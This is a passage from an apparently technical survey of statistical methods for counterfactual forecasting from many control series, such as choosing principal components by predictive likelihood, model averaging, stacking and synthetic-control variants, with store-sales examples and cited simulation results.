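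Extracting components from both periods may reveal this problem but can't fix it. The new pattern shows up as a second component. During training, that component added no information beyond the first, so its coefficient depends almost entirely on the analyst's starting values. If those were vague and the model includes both components, the forecast interval becomes very wide, as it should. Components from the training period alone would give a forecast of 2 with an interval that is too narrow.

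The disadvantage is that a single unusual event among the controls can change the predictors for every period. In February 2021 a snowstorm cut sales at many of the Tennessee control stores but missed the region of the treated stores. It fell in the eight weeks of conversion, so it did no harm. If it had come a few weeks later, it would have lowered the components in the evaluation period, and therefore the forecasts for stores where it had not snowed, however the analyst extracted the weights. With weights extracted from both periods, the storm could also have turned one component into a contrast between stores with and without snow, which would be useless for predicting the treated stores' sales during training.

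Each new week of control data slightly changes the components, including their past values, so an analyst who follows an intervention as it unfolds has to extract them again and rerun the training regression every week. Freezing the model in step 5 keeps out the treated units' later outcomes, but later control data still affect the component weights. The one-week-ahead forecasts within the training period rely on weights that partly reflect this later data, so nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, which slightly complicates using them to choose $h$. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with weights from the training period only. If the estimated effect changes noticeably, the controls have probably begun to move together in a different way, and the analyst should find out why before trusting either estimate.

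## Choosing the number of components by predictive likelihood

The analyst must choose $h$, the number of components, to be large enough to capture shared movements but small enough to limit noise. Because $Y(0)$ is missing in the evaluation period, Tierney and colleagues base the choice on the training period. They run the dynamic model once for each candidate number (1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 in the supermarket study), record how well each version predicted the treated stores' sales one week ahead, and average the forecasts, giving more weight to the versions that predicted better.

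### Scoring forecasts made one step ahead

Call the model with $h$ components $M_h$. Before each training week it gives a probability density for the outcomes of all treated units. Once the outcomes are known, the analyst evaluates that density at the values that occurred, which gives a high number if the model had put much of its probability near them. The product of these numbers over the training period is the predictive likelihood,

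$$L_h=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(Y_t\mid\text{data to }t-1,\;M_h).$$

By the chain rule of probability, this product equals the density that $M_h$ gave to the whole training record before the first week. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood, and it is what Bayes' rule requires for comparing models. If the candidates start with equal prior probabilities, their posterior probabilities are

$$\Pr(M_h\mid\text{data})=\frac{L_h}{\sum_kL_k}.$$

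In the notation of the dynamic model, the logarithm of one weekly factor is

$$\text{constant}-\tfrac12\log|v_tS_t|-\frac{n_t^*+q}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{e_t'(v_tS_t)^{-1}e_t}{n_t^*}\right).$$

The middle term falls as the forecast becomes more spread out, and the last term falls as the errors grow relative to that spread. The predictive likelihood therefore penalizes models whose forecasts are either too wide or too narrow.

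Because $S_t$ is a full covariance matrix, the score also depends on the predicted correlation between errors in different units. For example, two models might give the same point forecasts for two treated units, with a forecast variance of 1 for each unit and enough degrees of freedom to treat the forecasts as normal. The first model predicts a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, and the second predicts none. If both outcomes exceed their forecasts by 1, the first model scores 0.48 higher than the second. If one outcome is 1 too high and the other 1 too low, the first model scores 0.86 lower. The two models have the same squared errors in both cases, although they give different intervals for the total over stores.

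### Why surplus components lose

Adding a component can never worsen the fit of a least-squares regression to the data used to estimate its coefficients, so choosing by in-sample fit always leads to the largest model. The predictive likelihood can fall when a component is added, because each forecast uses coefficients estimated only from earlier weeks. After $t$ weeks, the estimation error in one unneeded coefficient adds roughly a fraction $1/t$ to the variance of the forecast error, which lowers the log likelihood by about $1/(2t)$. Over 52 weeks, these reductions add up to about 2.

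A special case gives an exact formula. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, derive the marginal likelihood of a regression with constant coefficients and known noise variance $\sigma^2$. Their prior for the coefficients has mean zero and a covariance matrix $g$ times that of the least-squares estimates, so a larger $g$ means a vaguer prior. It follows that adding one component for one treated unit changes the log likelihood by

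$$\frac{g}{1+g}\cdot\frac{\text{drop in the residual sum of squares}}{2\sigma^2}-\tfrac12\log(1+g).$$

A useless component lowers the residual sum of squares by $\sigma^2$ on average. With $g=52$, which gives the prior about as much information as one week of a 52-week training period, the first term averages 0.5 and the second is 2.0, for a net loss of 1.5. A component has to lower the sum of squares by about $4\sigma^2$ for the first term to match the second.

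Each treated unit needs its own coefficient on an added component, so the loss from a useless component grows in proportion to the number of treated units. With 16 units, such a component lowers the log predictive likelihood by about 24 on average, enough to reduce the larger model's probability to almost zero.

Discounting adds a further penalty for extra components, because it keeps uncertainty about their coefficients from shrinking to zero. With $\delta=0.95$, a useless coefficient lowers the log predictive likelihood by about 0.013 a week for each treated unit, however long training lasts. The predictive likelihood can also be used to compare discount factors, and Tierney and colleagues point out that the same averaging extends to them.

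### Averaging over the candidates

Suppose the models with one, two and three components end an invented training period with log predictive likelihoods of −210.0, −210.4 and −214.0. Only the differences matter, so the analyst can subtract the largest value from each before taking exponentials:

| Components | Log predictive likelihood | Difference from the best | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
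| 1 | −210.0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.59 |
| 2 | −210.4 | −0.4 | 0.670 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −214.0 | −4.0 | 0.018 | 0.01 |

Combining models with these weights is Bayesian model averaging. Of 10,000 simulated histories of the treated units, about 5,900 come from the one-component model, 4,000 from the two-component model and 100 from the three-component model.

Suppose the three models forecast totals of 100, 104 and 103, each with a standard deviation of 2. The average forecast is 101.6, with a standard deviation of 2.8, because the combined histories include both the differences between the models' forecasts and the uncertainty within each model. Using only the best model would give 100 ± 2 and would not show that a model with almost the same record forecasts 104.

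### Other rules for the number of components

Many analysts choose the number of components from the controls alone. The simplest rule keeps enough components to explain some share of the controls' variance, such as 90%, but the share is arbitrary. Another rule is to plot the sizes $s_i$ of the components (their singular values) in descending order and stop at the elbow, where the steep decline levels off. Agarwal and colleagues explain that an elbow should appear when the weakest shared movement is clearly larger than the strongest pattern that noise alone would produce.

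If a table of $m$ periods and $c$ series contains only independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, its largest singular value is about $\sigma(\sqrt m+\sqrt c)$. With 68 weeks and 43 stores this is $14.8\sigma$, so the first component would account for about 7.5% of the variance even though the stores had nothing in common. Threshold rules keep only the singular values above a limit computed in advance to exclude such noise patterns.

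Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed a family of information criteria in 2002 that add a penalty to the fit. One of them chooses the $k$ that minimises

$$\log V(k)+k\,\frac{c+m}{cm}\,\log\frac{cm}{c+m},$$

where $V(k)$ is the average squared residual of the control series after removing $k$ components. For 43 stores and 68 weeks the penalty is 0.124 per component, so each new component has to remove at least 11.7% of the variance that the earlier ones left.

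All these rules choose the same number of components whatever the treated unit is. Xu (2017), in *Generalized Synthetic Control Method*, also uses the treated units. He estimates the factors from the controls and tests them on the treated units' outcomes before the intervention. The procedure leaves out one pre-intervention period at a time, estimates the treated units' loadings from the other pre-intervention periods, and predicts the omitted outcomes. According to its documentation at the R Project, his software by default tries zero to five factors and chooses the number with the lowest mean squared prediction error, but it can use an information criterion instead.

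| Rule | Data that decide | What the rule optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, elbow plot | Controls | A compact description of the controls |
| Singular-value threshold | Controls | Separation of shared movements from noise |
| Bai–Ng criteria | Controls | Fit to the controls, less a penalty |
| Cross-validation | Treated units before the intervention | Squared error of point forecasts for omitted periods |
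| Predictive likelihood | Treated units before the intervention, in time order | Density of one-step forecasts, including spread and correlation |

Cross-validation has the advantage of needing no prior distribution, but it uses later weeks to predict earlier ones, and large stores dominate the sum of squared errors if it is unscaled. It also ignores the width of the forecast intervals. The predictive likelihood is therefore a more relevant criterion for an analyst whose conclusion depends on whether an interval includes zero.

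### Small components that matter

Even with the right number of components, the selection may be wrong, because components are ranked by how much variance they explain in the controls, not by how well they predict the treated unit. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) objected to textbooks that recommended routinely dropping low-variance components, and gave examples where such components were among the best predictors.

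His clearest example is predicting the height of the cloud base at an airport. Surface temperature and dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated) tend to rise and fall together, so a component close to their sum has a large variance. But cloud height depends on humidity, and so on the difference between them. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, the last component was approximately this difference, and it was easily the most important predictor although it accounted for only 0.4% of the total variation. In a chemical engineering example with nine predictors, the eighth component mattered despite accounting for only 0.06%.

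The same thing could happen with stores. Suppose 40 control stores are in cities and three are beside a lake, where sales peak in summer. The lake pattern might be only the fifth component of the controls, yet it would matter most for forecasting sales at a treated store by the lake. Scoring models on the treated stores only partly helps, because a model with the first $h$ components can't include the fifth without the second, third and fourth.

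If components two to four are useless and only one of the 16 treated stores, the lake store, needs the fifth, then including all five would lower the total log predictive likelihood by about 94, at the earlier figure of 1.5 per surplus coefficient. The lake store alone would have to make up this loss, which over 52 weeks would require the fifth component to cut its forecast errors to about a sixth of their size. The averaging would therefore almost certainly exclude a component that this store badly needs.

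One remedy is to score subsets of components instead of only the first $h$. Tierney and colleagues define their models in a way that allows this, but in the study they vary only the number of components. Ten components have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and the computation is fast enough to score them all, although comparing more subsets makes it more likely that one scores well by chance. Another remedy is to model the unusual store separately and give up its estimated correlations with the other stores.

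Jolliffe's warning applies less to very small components of sales data. His examples had few predictors, and the airport temperatures in them were measured precisely. In a set of 43 noisy sales series, a component with 0.4% of the variance would be mostly noise, and any useful signal in it would be hard to recover. The components most worth checking are the medium-sized ones just after the point where a rule based on the controls would stop adding components.

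### Priors on the extra coefficients

The penalty on surplus components depends on the prior distribution of their coefficients. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider a coefficient whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1, with a normal prior of standard deviation 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the estimate, since all three priors are essentially flat over that range, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. With 16 treated units, an extra component adds 16 coefficients, so a tenfold increase in their prior standard deviation would divide the model's posterior probability by about $10^{16}$.

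A vague prior can even make the method reject the true model. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, simulated 100 observations from a straight line with known noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. The log marginal likelihoods were:

| Prior variance of the slope and curvature | Constant | Line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
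| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |

With equal prior probabilities for the models, the line has a weight of 0.77 under the first prior. Under the second prior, the line has a weight of 0.12 and the constant has 0.88.

The problem lies in the earliest forecasts, which depend on the prior and very little data. Fong and Holmes show that when the order of the data carries no information, the log marginal likelihood equals a sum of cross-validation scores over every size of held-out set, including one that holds out all the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) also calls it "a bit odd" to include validation sets that large. A tenth of the terms in the sum come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data.

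Fong and Holmes's remedy is to train the models on part of the data before scoring begins. When they reserved a tenth of the observations for this, the straight line scored best under every prior they tried. The remedy also applies to a model with discounting, but their cross-validation result does not, because the order of the observations matters in such a model. Tierney and colleagues took their starting values from earlier data, which has much the same effect. An analyst without such data can leave the first ten or so training weeks out of the product. With or without earlier data, the analyst should recompute the weights with a prior twice as wide.

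### Weights that are too certain

Small differences in predictive likelihood can change the weights considerably. Suppose that in one training week of the invented example, the second model's error had been 1.4 forecast standard deviations and the first model's had been 2. With equal forecast variances, this would shift the difference in log likelihood by 1.0 in favour of the second model and change the weights from 0.59 and 0.40 to 0.35 and 0.64. In the study by Tierney and colleagues, the one- and two-component models finished almost level, but nearly all the weight moved from one to the other during training.

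Many treated units make such swings larger. If one model's forecast standard deviations are 1% smaller than another's in all 16 stores, and both models are well calibrated, its log score is on average 0.16 higher each week. After 52 weeks the difference is 8.4, which gives odds of about 4,000 to 1 in favor of the first model, even though its gain in accuracy hardly matters in practice. These odds would be correct if one of the two models had generated the sales data, but neither did.

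Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show that when every candidate model is wrong, one can still get a probability near 1, even if it is no closer to the truth than the others. They toss a fair coin and compare two models, one with a 40% chance of heads and one with 60%. The models are equally wrong, so a sensible method would give each a probability near 0.5. With 1,000 tosses, however, one of them gets a probability above 0.99 in about 73% of data sets, and with a million tosses in over 99%. If the chances of heads are instead 42% and 60%, the first model is closer to the truth and its probability eventually approaches 1, but after 1,000 tosses the worse model still has a probability above 0.99 in about 15% of data sets.

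Similar overconfidence occurs in published work. Oelrich and colleagues re-examined a well-known comparison of nine macroeconomic models in which one had received a probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times in blocks of neighbouring periods. Some model received more than 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but which model did so varied among five of the nine.

Models that differ only in $h$ are less prone to this, because the two-component model contains the one-component model. Oelrich and colleagues show that the flexibility two models share adds nothing to the sampling variance of their log likelihood ratio. By their formula, if the model assumes the right noise variance, adding a useless component for one treated unit changes the log likelihood by −1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the model assumes a quarter of the true variance, the average change is close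 to zero and the standard deviation is 2.8, so the useless component is kept or dropped by chance. Getting the forecast variances right therefore matters for choosing $h$ as well as for the final intervals.

One way to make the weights less extreme is to discount old evidence about the models, as the dynamic model already does for coefficients. If a score that is $n$ weeks old counts $0.95^n$ times as much as a new one, the odds of 4,000 to 1 fall to about 20 to 1.

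Stacking, which Yao and colleagues recommend, changes the objective instead. Bayesian model averaging looks for the single model closest to the truth and settles on it as data accumulate, even when all the models are wrong. Stacking looks for the mixture of models that predicts best:

$$\max_{w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_kw_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),\qquad w_k\ge0,\;\;\sum_kw_k=1,$$

where $y_{-i}$ is all the data except observation $i$. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives this a Bayesian justification in large samples for the case where a true model exists but is not on the list. For time series, the analyst can replace $y_{-i}$ with the data up to the previous week, so that no forecast uses the future.

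Suppose that over 52 weeks model A gives the outcome a density of 0.4 in 27 weeks and 0.1 in the other 25, and model B does the reverse. A's predictive likelihood is 16 times B's, so Bayesian model averaging gives A a weight of 0.94, while stacking gives it 0.53. The stacked mixture has a log score of −72.0, compared with −82.3 for A alone, because the density from a nearly even mixture never falls as low as 0.1.

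Stacking does not specify how to simulate a total over the evaluation period. The analyst can pick a model separately for each simulated week, which lets the models' errors partly cancel over 16 weeks, or use a single model for each simulated history, which prevents this cancellation. Using a single model per history is safer when a model that forecasts too high in one week is likely to do so in the next, as usually happens when the model is missing a component.

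### One week ahead or sixteen

All the scores so far measure accuracy one week ahead, but the estimated effect depends on forecasts for the whole evaluation period, made with no new data from the treated units. Tierney and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and leave it for later work. The scores could therefore favour the wrong components. If a treated unit's coefficient on a component changes quickly, the latest estimate may be useful for the first week's forecast but worthless by the sixteenth week.

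Lavine, Lindon and West (2019), in *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*, simulated almost exactly this situation. Their series depended on two predictors, one with a rapidly changing coefficient and one with a fairly steady coefficient. They compared standard model probabilities with probabilities of the form

$$\Pr(M\mid\text{data})\propto\Pr(M)\,e^{\tau s(M)},$$

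in which the score $s(M)$ can measure whatever the forecast is for and $\tau$ sets how strongly the score counts. Here the score was a discounted sum of log densities for forecasts made 25 periods ahead. The most probable model under this score always left out the unstable predictor, while one-step scoring almost always kept it. Forecasts weighted by the 25-step score had smaller errors at every horizon from 1 to 25.

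The advantage was less uniform in real data. Lavine and colleagues forecast US inflation, consumption and the ten-year Treasury yield each month from 1996 to 2016. Scoring models on their 24-month-ahead forecasts improved long-range accuracy, but standard averaging was more accurate at short horizons. An analyst estimating the total effect over 16 weeks needs accuracy at both short and long horizons, so neither a one-week nor a 16-week score is quite right.

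Scoring the joint density of each 16-week path would change little in the model of Tierney and colleagues, although Lavine and colleagues had some success with a version that simulates the coefficients forward. The simulation in Tierney and colleagues' model updates the model after every simulated week, so by the chain rule the density of a path is the product of the 16 one-step densities. Adding up the scores of overlapping paths would count the same weekly scores up to 16 times each. Scoring the forecast of the 16-week total would be a different test, because errors that persist from week to week accumulate in the total. But there is little data for this, since 52 training weeks contain only three separate 16-week stretches, and forecasts for the first would rest on the starting values alone.

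Bayesian predictive synthesis takes a more flexible approach to combining models. McAlinn, Aastveit and colleagues (2019), in *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, treat each model's forecast as a predictor in a further dynamic regression. For a single outcome series it is

$$y_t=\theta_{0t}+\sum_{j}\theta_{jt}x_{jt}+\nu_t,$$

where $x_{jt}$ is a draw from model $j$'s forecast distribution. The coefficients can drift and need not sum to one, and the intercept can correct a bias that all the models share, which no ordinary average can do. In forecasts of six US macroeconomic series, this method outperformed Bayesian model averaging, pools with weights chosen for predictive score, and every individual model. *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* extends the idea by also judging models on the results of the decisions they lead to, which would suit a company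 deciding whether to extend a change to more stores.

*A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song, 2025) applies predictive synthesis to exchange rates, which economists have long struggled to forecast better than by assuming no change. The model weights can drift, stay constant, turn negative or fall to zero for a time. The method outperformed several well-known ways of combining models.

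These gains come from forecasting problems in which new outcomes keep arriving, so the combination can keep adjusting. In a counterfactual forecast, the analyst has to stop updating the weights when the intervention begins, just as with the coefficients. Models with one, two and three components also tend to make similar forecasts, so a year of training data may provide little information about three separate drifting weights. For a short training period, averaging over $h$ with a sensible prior is more dependable, provided the analyst also reports the effect under each number of components that predicted nearly as well as the best.

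## Other ways to use many control series

Principal component regression builds its predictors from the control series alone and keeps only the leading components. Some of the main alternatives keep individual controls as predictors and use selection or shrinkage to prevent overfitting. Others use more information to estimate the factors, add back some of what the leading components omit, or model the treated and control series together.

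### Selecting and shrinking individual controls

CausalImpact is the R package for the model that Brodersen and colleagues published in 2015. In simplified form, the model is

$$Y_{1t}(0)=m_t+\sum_{j}\beta_jx_{jt}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \beta_j\begin{cases}=0&\text{with probability }1-\pi\\ \sim N(0,s_j^2)&\text{with probability }\pi,\end{cases}$$

where $m_t$ is a level that can drift. Statisticians call this prior spike-and-slab: the spike is the probability of a coefficient being exactly zero, and the slab is the wide normal distribution. An analyst who expects three of 43 controls to be useful sets $\pi=3/43$, or 0.07. The software then draws thousands of sets of controls according to their posterior probability and forecasts from each, so a control that appears in 40% of the sets influences 40% of the simulated histories.

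This works well when a few controls resemble the treated unit much more than the rest do, but less well when all the controls are equally noisy versions of the same factor. Suppose the treated unit and 43 controls follow one factor with variance 1, and each control adds independent noise of variance 1. The best forecast from $k$ controls multiplies their average by $k/(k+1)$. If the factor rises by 10, the forecast rises on average by 7.5 with three controls and by 9.8 with all 43. Averaging the forecasts from many sets of three controls removes much of the noise but not the shortfall, because the shortfall is on average the same for every set. Only a training period long enough to shift the posterior towards larger sets would correct it.

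Ridge-augmented synthetic control, which Eli Ben-Michael, Avi Feller and Jesse Rothstein published in 2021, starts from the original synthetic control weights $\hat w^{\text{sc}}$ and lets them move if this improves the fit. With $y$ for the treated unit's training outcomes and $Z$ for the training table of controls, the new weights solve

$$\min_w\;\frac{1}{2r}\|y-Zw\|^2+\frac12\|w-\hat w^{\text{sc}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jw_j=1.$$

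The weights can now be negative, and a smaller $r$ allows more extrapolation. In the earlier example with three controls, where the correct forecast was 6, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Weights | Forecast | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original synthetic control | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Ridge-augmented, $r=2$ | (−0.2, −0.2, 1.4) | 4.8 | 2.04 |
| Ridge-augmented, $r$ near 0 | (−0.5, −0.5, 2) | 6 | 4.5 |
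| Principal component regression | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 6 | 1.5 |

The last column is the factor by which the forecast multiplies the noise variance of a single control. Augmentation gives the correct forecast here, but its factor is large because its weights must still sum to one, so it has to give two controls negative weights to offset a weight above one on the third.

Several Bayesian models stay closer to the original constraints. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls*, give each control (or "donor") an on–off indicator $s_j$ and a positive size $u_j$, and define the weights as

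$$w_j=\frac{s_ju_j}{\sum_ks_ku_k},\qquad s_j\sim\text{Bernoulli}(\eta),\quad u_j\sim\text{Gamma with mean }1.$$

Excluded controls have a weight of exactly zero, and the other weights are positive and sum to one. Martinez and Vives-i-Bastida (2024) had proposed a softer constraint, $w_j\sim N(m_j,\tau_j^2)$, in which only the prior means $m_j$ must be non-negative and sum to one. Xu and Zhou (2025) use this soft constraint and also select which controls to include. With a soft constraint, the forecast can fall outside the range of the controls if the training data support this, which is impossible with a hard constraint.

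Lee and colleagues prove that their posterior settles on the true set of donors as the training period lengthens, provided that no set lacking a true donor can track the treated unit about as well. That condition is hard to meet when the controls share factors, as their simulations confirm. They generated 30 controls, of which three made up the treated unit, with 40 training periods and 10 evaluation periods. The comparison model used all 30 donors with a uniform prior on the weights:

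| How the controls were generated | Error with donor selection | Error with all donors | Share of true donors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, unequal true weights | 2.05 | 3.60 | 0.80 |
| Independently, equal true weights | 1.23 | 2.36 | 0.97 |
| From four factors, unequal true weights | 1.64 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| From four factors, equal true weights | 1.57 | 1.56 | 0.44 |

(The errors are root mean squared errors after the intervention.)

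When the series shared factors, selection often picked the wrong donors, but this made little difference because those donors had the same factors. Donor selection therefore adds little in the situation principal components are meant for. The errors also come from an easier task than counterfactual forecasting, because both models fitted a constant effect to the treated unit's later outcomes. The procedure of Tierney and colleagues instead fixes the model before those outcomes are observed.

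### Estimating the factors with more information

Xu's generalised synthetic control adds measured characteristics to the factor model:

$$Y_{it}(0)=x_{it}'\beta+\mu_i'\lambda_t+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

The software estimates $\beta$ and the factors $\lambda_t$ from the controls, alternating between them until both stop changing. With these held fixed, it regresses each treated unit's training outcomes, minus $x_{it}'\beta$, on the factors to get the unit's loadings $\mu_i$. Without covariates, this is nearly the same as principal component regression with constant coefficients. Covariates help when something measurable, such as a store's opening hours, drives much of the variation, because no component is then needed to capture that variation. Xu applied the method to election-day voter registration in American states and found that turnout rose in the states that adopted it early but not clearly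 in those that adopted it later.

Xun Pang, Licheng Liu and Yiqing Xu published a Bayesian version in 2022. Its factor part is

$$\sum_{k}\omega_k\,\mu_{ik}\lambda_{kt},\qquad \lambda_{kt}=\phi_k\lambda_{k,t-1}+\text{noise}.$$

The analyst includes more factors than necessary, and the prior pulls each scale $\omega_k$ towards zero unless the data support that factor, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of factors. The effects of covariates can also vary across units and over time. The model estimates its factors from all outcomes without the intervention, including those of the treated units before the intervention began. A movement that is minor among the controls but important to the treated units can therefore become a factor, which partly solves the problem of the lake store. However, simulation is slow, and Li and colleagues cite the burden of specifying and computing such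 models as a reason for seeking formulas that update in one step.

Instrumented principal component analysis uses covariates to predict the loadings. In Cong Wang's 2024 adaptation to counterfactuals,

$$Y_{it}(0)=(z_{it}'\Gamma)\lambda_t+\varepsilon_{it},$$

so a unit's sensitivity to each factor depends on its current characteristics $z_{it}$. A store that doubles in size can become more sensitive to the holiday season. The matrix $\Gamma$ has one entry per characteristic and factor, however many units there are. Three characteristics and two factors require six numbers, whereas separate loadings for 16 treated stores require 32. The saving is worthwhile when training is short and the characteristics really do explain how units respond. If they do not, the method forces stores with different behaviour but similar measurements to have the same loadings.

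### Putting back what the factors leave out

After removing the factors, principal component regression treats what remains of each control as noise. Fan, Masini and Medeiros (2020), in *Do We Exploit all Information for Counterfactual Analysis?*, argue that some of it is useful. Their method, FarmTreat, first removes trends and calendar effects from each series. It then extracts factors from the controls, estimates the treated unit's loadings from the training period, and regresses the treated unit's residual on the controls' residuals $u_t$:

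$$Y_{1t}(0)=\gamma'x_t+\mu_1'\lambda_t+\theta'u_t+v_t.$$

There can be more controls than training periods, so FarmTreat estimates $\theta$ by LASSO, a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero. Principal component regression is the special case $\theta=0$. Its forecast error contains $\theta'u_t+v_t$, while FarmTreat's contains only $v_t$, apart from estimation error.

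The residuals are informative when a few controls share a local movement with the treated unit but are too few to produce a leading component. Suppose the treated store's residual is the sum of a local movement, perhaps from tourism, and noise, each with variance 1. Two neighbouring control stores have the same local movement and the same amount of noise. Using their residuals reduces the variance of the treated store's forecast error from 2 to 1.33. The analyst still has to find those two stores, whose residuals each have a correlation of 0.5 with the treated store's. In 52 weeks of data, the largest of 43 chance correlations is typically about 0.35, so a correlation of 0.5 would usually stand out, but one of 0.3 would not.

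Fan and colleagues' simulations show how much data this takes. The treated unit's residual was the sum of two controls' residuals plus noise, all with equal variance. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated average effect over five periods:

| Training periods | Series | LASSO on the raw controls | Principal component regression | FarmTreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1.55 | 5.66 | 2.01 |
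| 100 | 200 | 0.65 | 1.57 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

FarmTreat did better than principal component regression at every sample size tested. It beat the plain LASSO only with at least 100 training periods and at least twice as many series as periods. With perfect knowledge of the factors and coefficients, the errors would have been 0.15 for principal component regression and 0.05 for FarmTreat, which came close to that limit in the largest samples. Fan and colleagues attribute much of principal component regression's error to poorly estimated factors, which FarmTreat's use of the residuals partly corrects. This would explain why FarmTreat also did better in simulations where the controls' residuals were unrelated to the treated unit's. With 50 training periods, none of the methods gave a reliable test. At the 1% level, they wrongly found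 an effect in 25% to 40% of simulations.

The same paper applies FarmTreat to a price experiment by a Brazilian retail chain. For each of five products, the chain changed the price in about 100 municipalities and kept it fixed in more than 300 others. Fan and colleagues tested whether each treated municipality's residuals were linked to the controls' residuals. The median p-value ranged from 0.07 to 0.34 across the products, so most municipalities showed no link at the 5% level. For one product, however, a quarter of the municipalities had p-values of 0.008 or less. These results suggest that the residuals matter for some municipalities and add little for most, which is a narrower finding than the paper's conclusion that components alone are inadequate.

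### Modelling treated and control series jointly

Tierney and colleagues take the components as given and model only the treated units. Li and colleagues also model how the controls evolve. Let $a_{ct}$ and $a_{et}$ be the values that the control and treated series would have if they followed their own trends exactly. The model has two parts:

$$y_{ct}\sim N(a_{ct},\Sigma_{ct}),$$

$$y_{et}\mid y_{ct}\sim N\big(a_{et}+B_t(y_{ct}-a_{ct}),\;\Psi_t\big),\qquad B_t=\Sigma_{ect}\Sigma_{ct}^{-1}.$$

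The matrix $\Sigma_{ct}$ contains the covariances among controls, $\Sigma_{ect}$ contains those between treated and control series, and $\Psi_t$ is the variation that the controls cannot explain. The forecast is the treated series' own trend, adjusted for how far the controls are from their trends. Suppose there is one control, with variance 4 and a covariance of 3 with the treated unit, and the trends predict 50 for the control and 100 for the treated unit. If the control's actual value is 56, the forecast becomes $100+\tfrac34\times6=104.5$.

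Once the intervention begins, new data update only the first part of the model. The estimated links between treated units and controls stay as they were at the end of training, but discounting makes them less certain with each period. Without this split, the fast updating formulas would fail when the treated outcomes are missing.

Li and colleagues illustrate the model with one simulated data set of two controls and two treated series, with an intervention at period 30. One treated series sped up after that point for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Forecasting it from its own trend worked poorly, but conditioning on the controls, with which it was highly correlated, brought the forecast close to the true counterfactual. The other treated series was only weakly correlated with the controls, and its forecast fell between its trend and the true counterfactual.

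They also estimated how promotions affected spending by the 225 heavily promoted households mentioned earlier. The correlation between this group's average spending and that of the unexposed group was only about −0.05. Splitting both groups by their loadings on the second principal component produced four strongly correlated series. Over the 12 weeks after the promotions began, the 90% interval for the low-loading group's gain only just included zero, and the other group's estimated gain was smaller. This is modest evidence that the promotions worked. The retailer had also targeted them at households that already spent more.

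The number of series seriously constrains a joint model. Under the earlier formula for the degrees of freedom, a joint model of all 59 stores in the supermarket study would need a volatility discount factor above 0.983, or its forecast distribution would eventually become undefined. An analyst with many controls would first have to condense them, perhaps into components.

Vrotsos and West (2025), in *Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Modeling*, avoid this limit by giving each series its own short list of predictors, which they call its parents:

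$$y_{jt}=x_{jt}'\phi_{jt}+\sum_{i\in P_j}\gamma_{ji,t}\,y_{it}+\nu_{jt}.$$

Here $P_j$ is the list for series $j$, $x_{jt}$ holds a constant and any outside predictors, and the coefficients can change over time. The noise terms are independent, so within a period the series depend on each other only through their parents. A treated store by a lake can have the lakeside controls as parents without every other store having to use them. The equations also imply factors. The singular value decomposition of $\Gamma_t$, the matrix of the $\gamma$ coefficients, gives weighted sums of the parent series that act as shared movements. Unlike principal components, these sums each contain only a few series and can be correlated with one another.

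Parents may themselves be treated units, whose counterfactual outcomes are missing. In each period after the intervention, the method simulates the missing outcomes given the observed controls, then updates the coefficients as if the simulated values were data. Units can start treatment at different times. If a unit adopts a policy later, the method can count its untreated outcomes as missing from that later date.

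Vrotsos and West apply the model to growth in GDP per person in 16 countries from 1961 to 2003, to study the effect of German reunification in 1990. Analysts usually treat the other countries as controls. Lee and colleagues did so, and their model put most of the weight on Switzerland and Japan. Vrotsos and West allow that reunification may also have affected growth in other countries, especially in Europe, and keep only Australia and New Zealand as controls. In one of their graphs, Germany's parents are Belgium and the United States, with coefficients of about 0.46 and 0.35 in 1990, so the model must simulate both countries before forecasting Germany.

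German growth fell well below the forecast, most clearly from 1992 to 1994. Austria and Britain also grew more slowly than forecast, though by less. To measure the evidence for a change, Vrotsos and West use an outcome adaptive model, an idea from Li and colleagues. This is a second copy of the model that continues to learn from the treated units' actual outcomes, with a lower discount factor at the intervention so that it adapts quickly. The two models started at even odds in 1989, and the probability of the adaptive copy relative to the counterfactual model reached 0.99 in 1994.

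That figure is strong evidence that something changed, but not that reunification caused the change. Vrotsos and West acknowledge the early 1990s recession in Western economies as a confounder, and two Pacific economies are of little use for estimating how deep a European recession would have been without reunification. Dropping the other 13 countries as controls guards against spillovers but also removes the series that would have tracked the recession best.

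Their model averaging had a problem similar to that of choosing $h$ by a total score. One of the eight candidate graphs, which had many parents, gained most of the probability during training, largely because it predicted one or two countries better. Those countries had little relevance to the question about Germany, and a much sparser graph gave practically the same counterfactual forecasts.

### Forecasting the factors themselves

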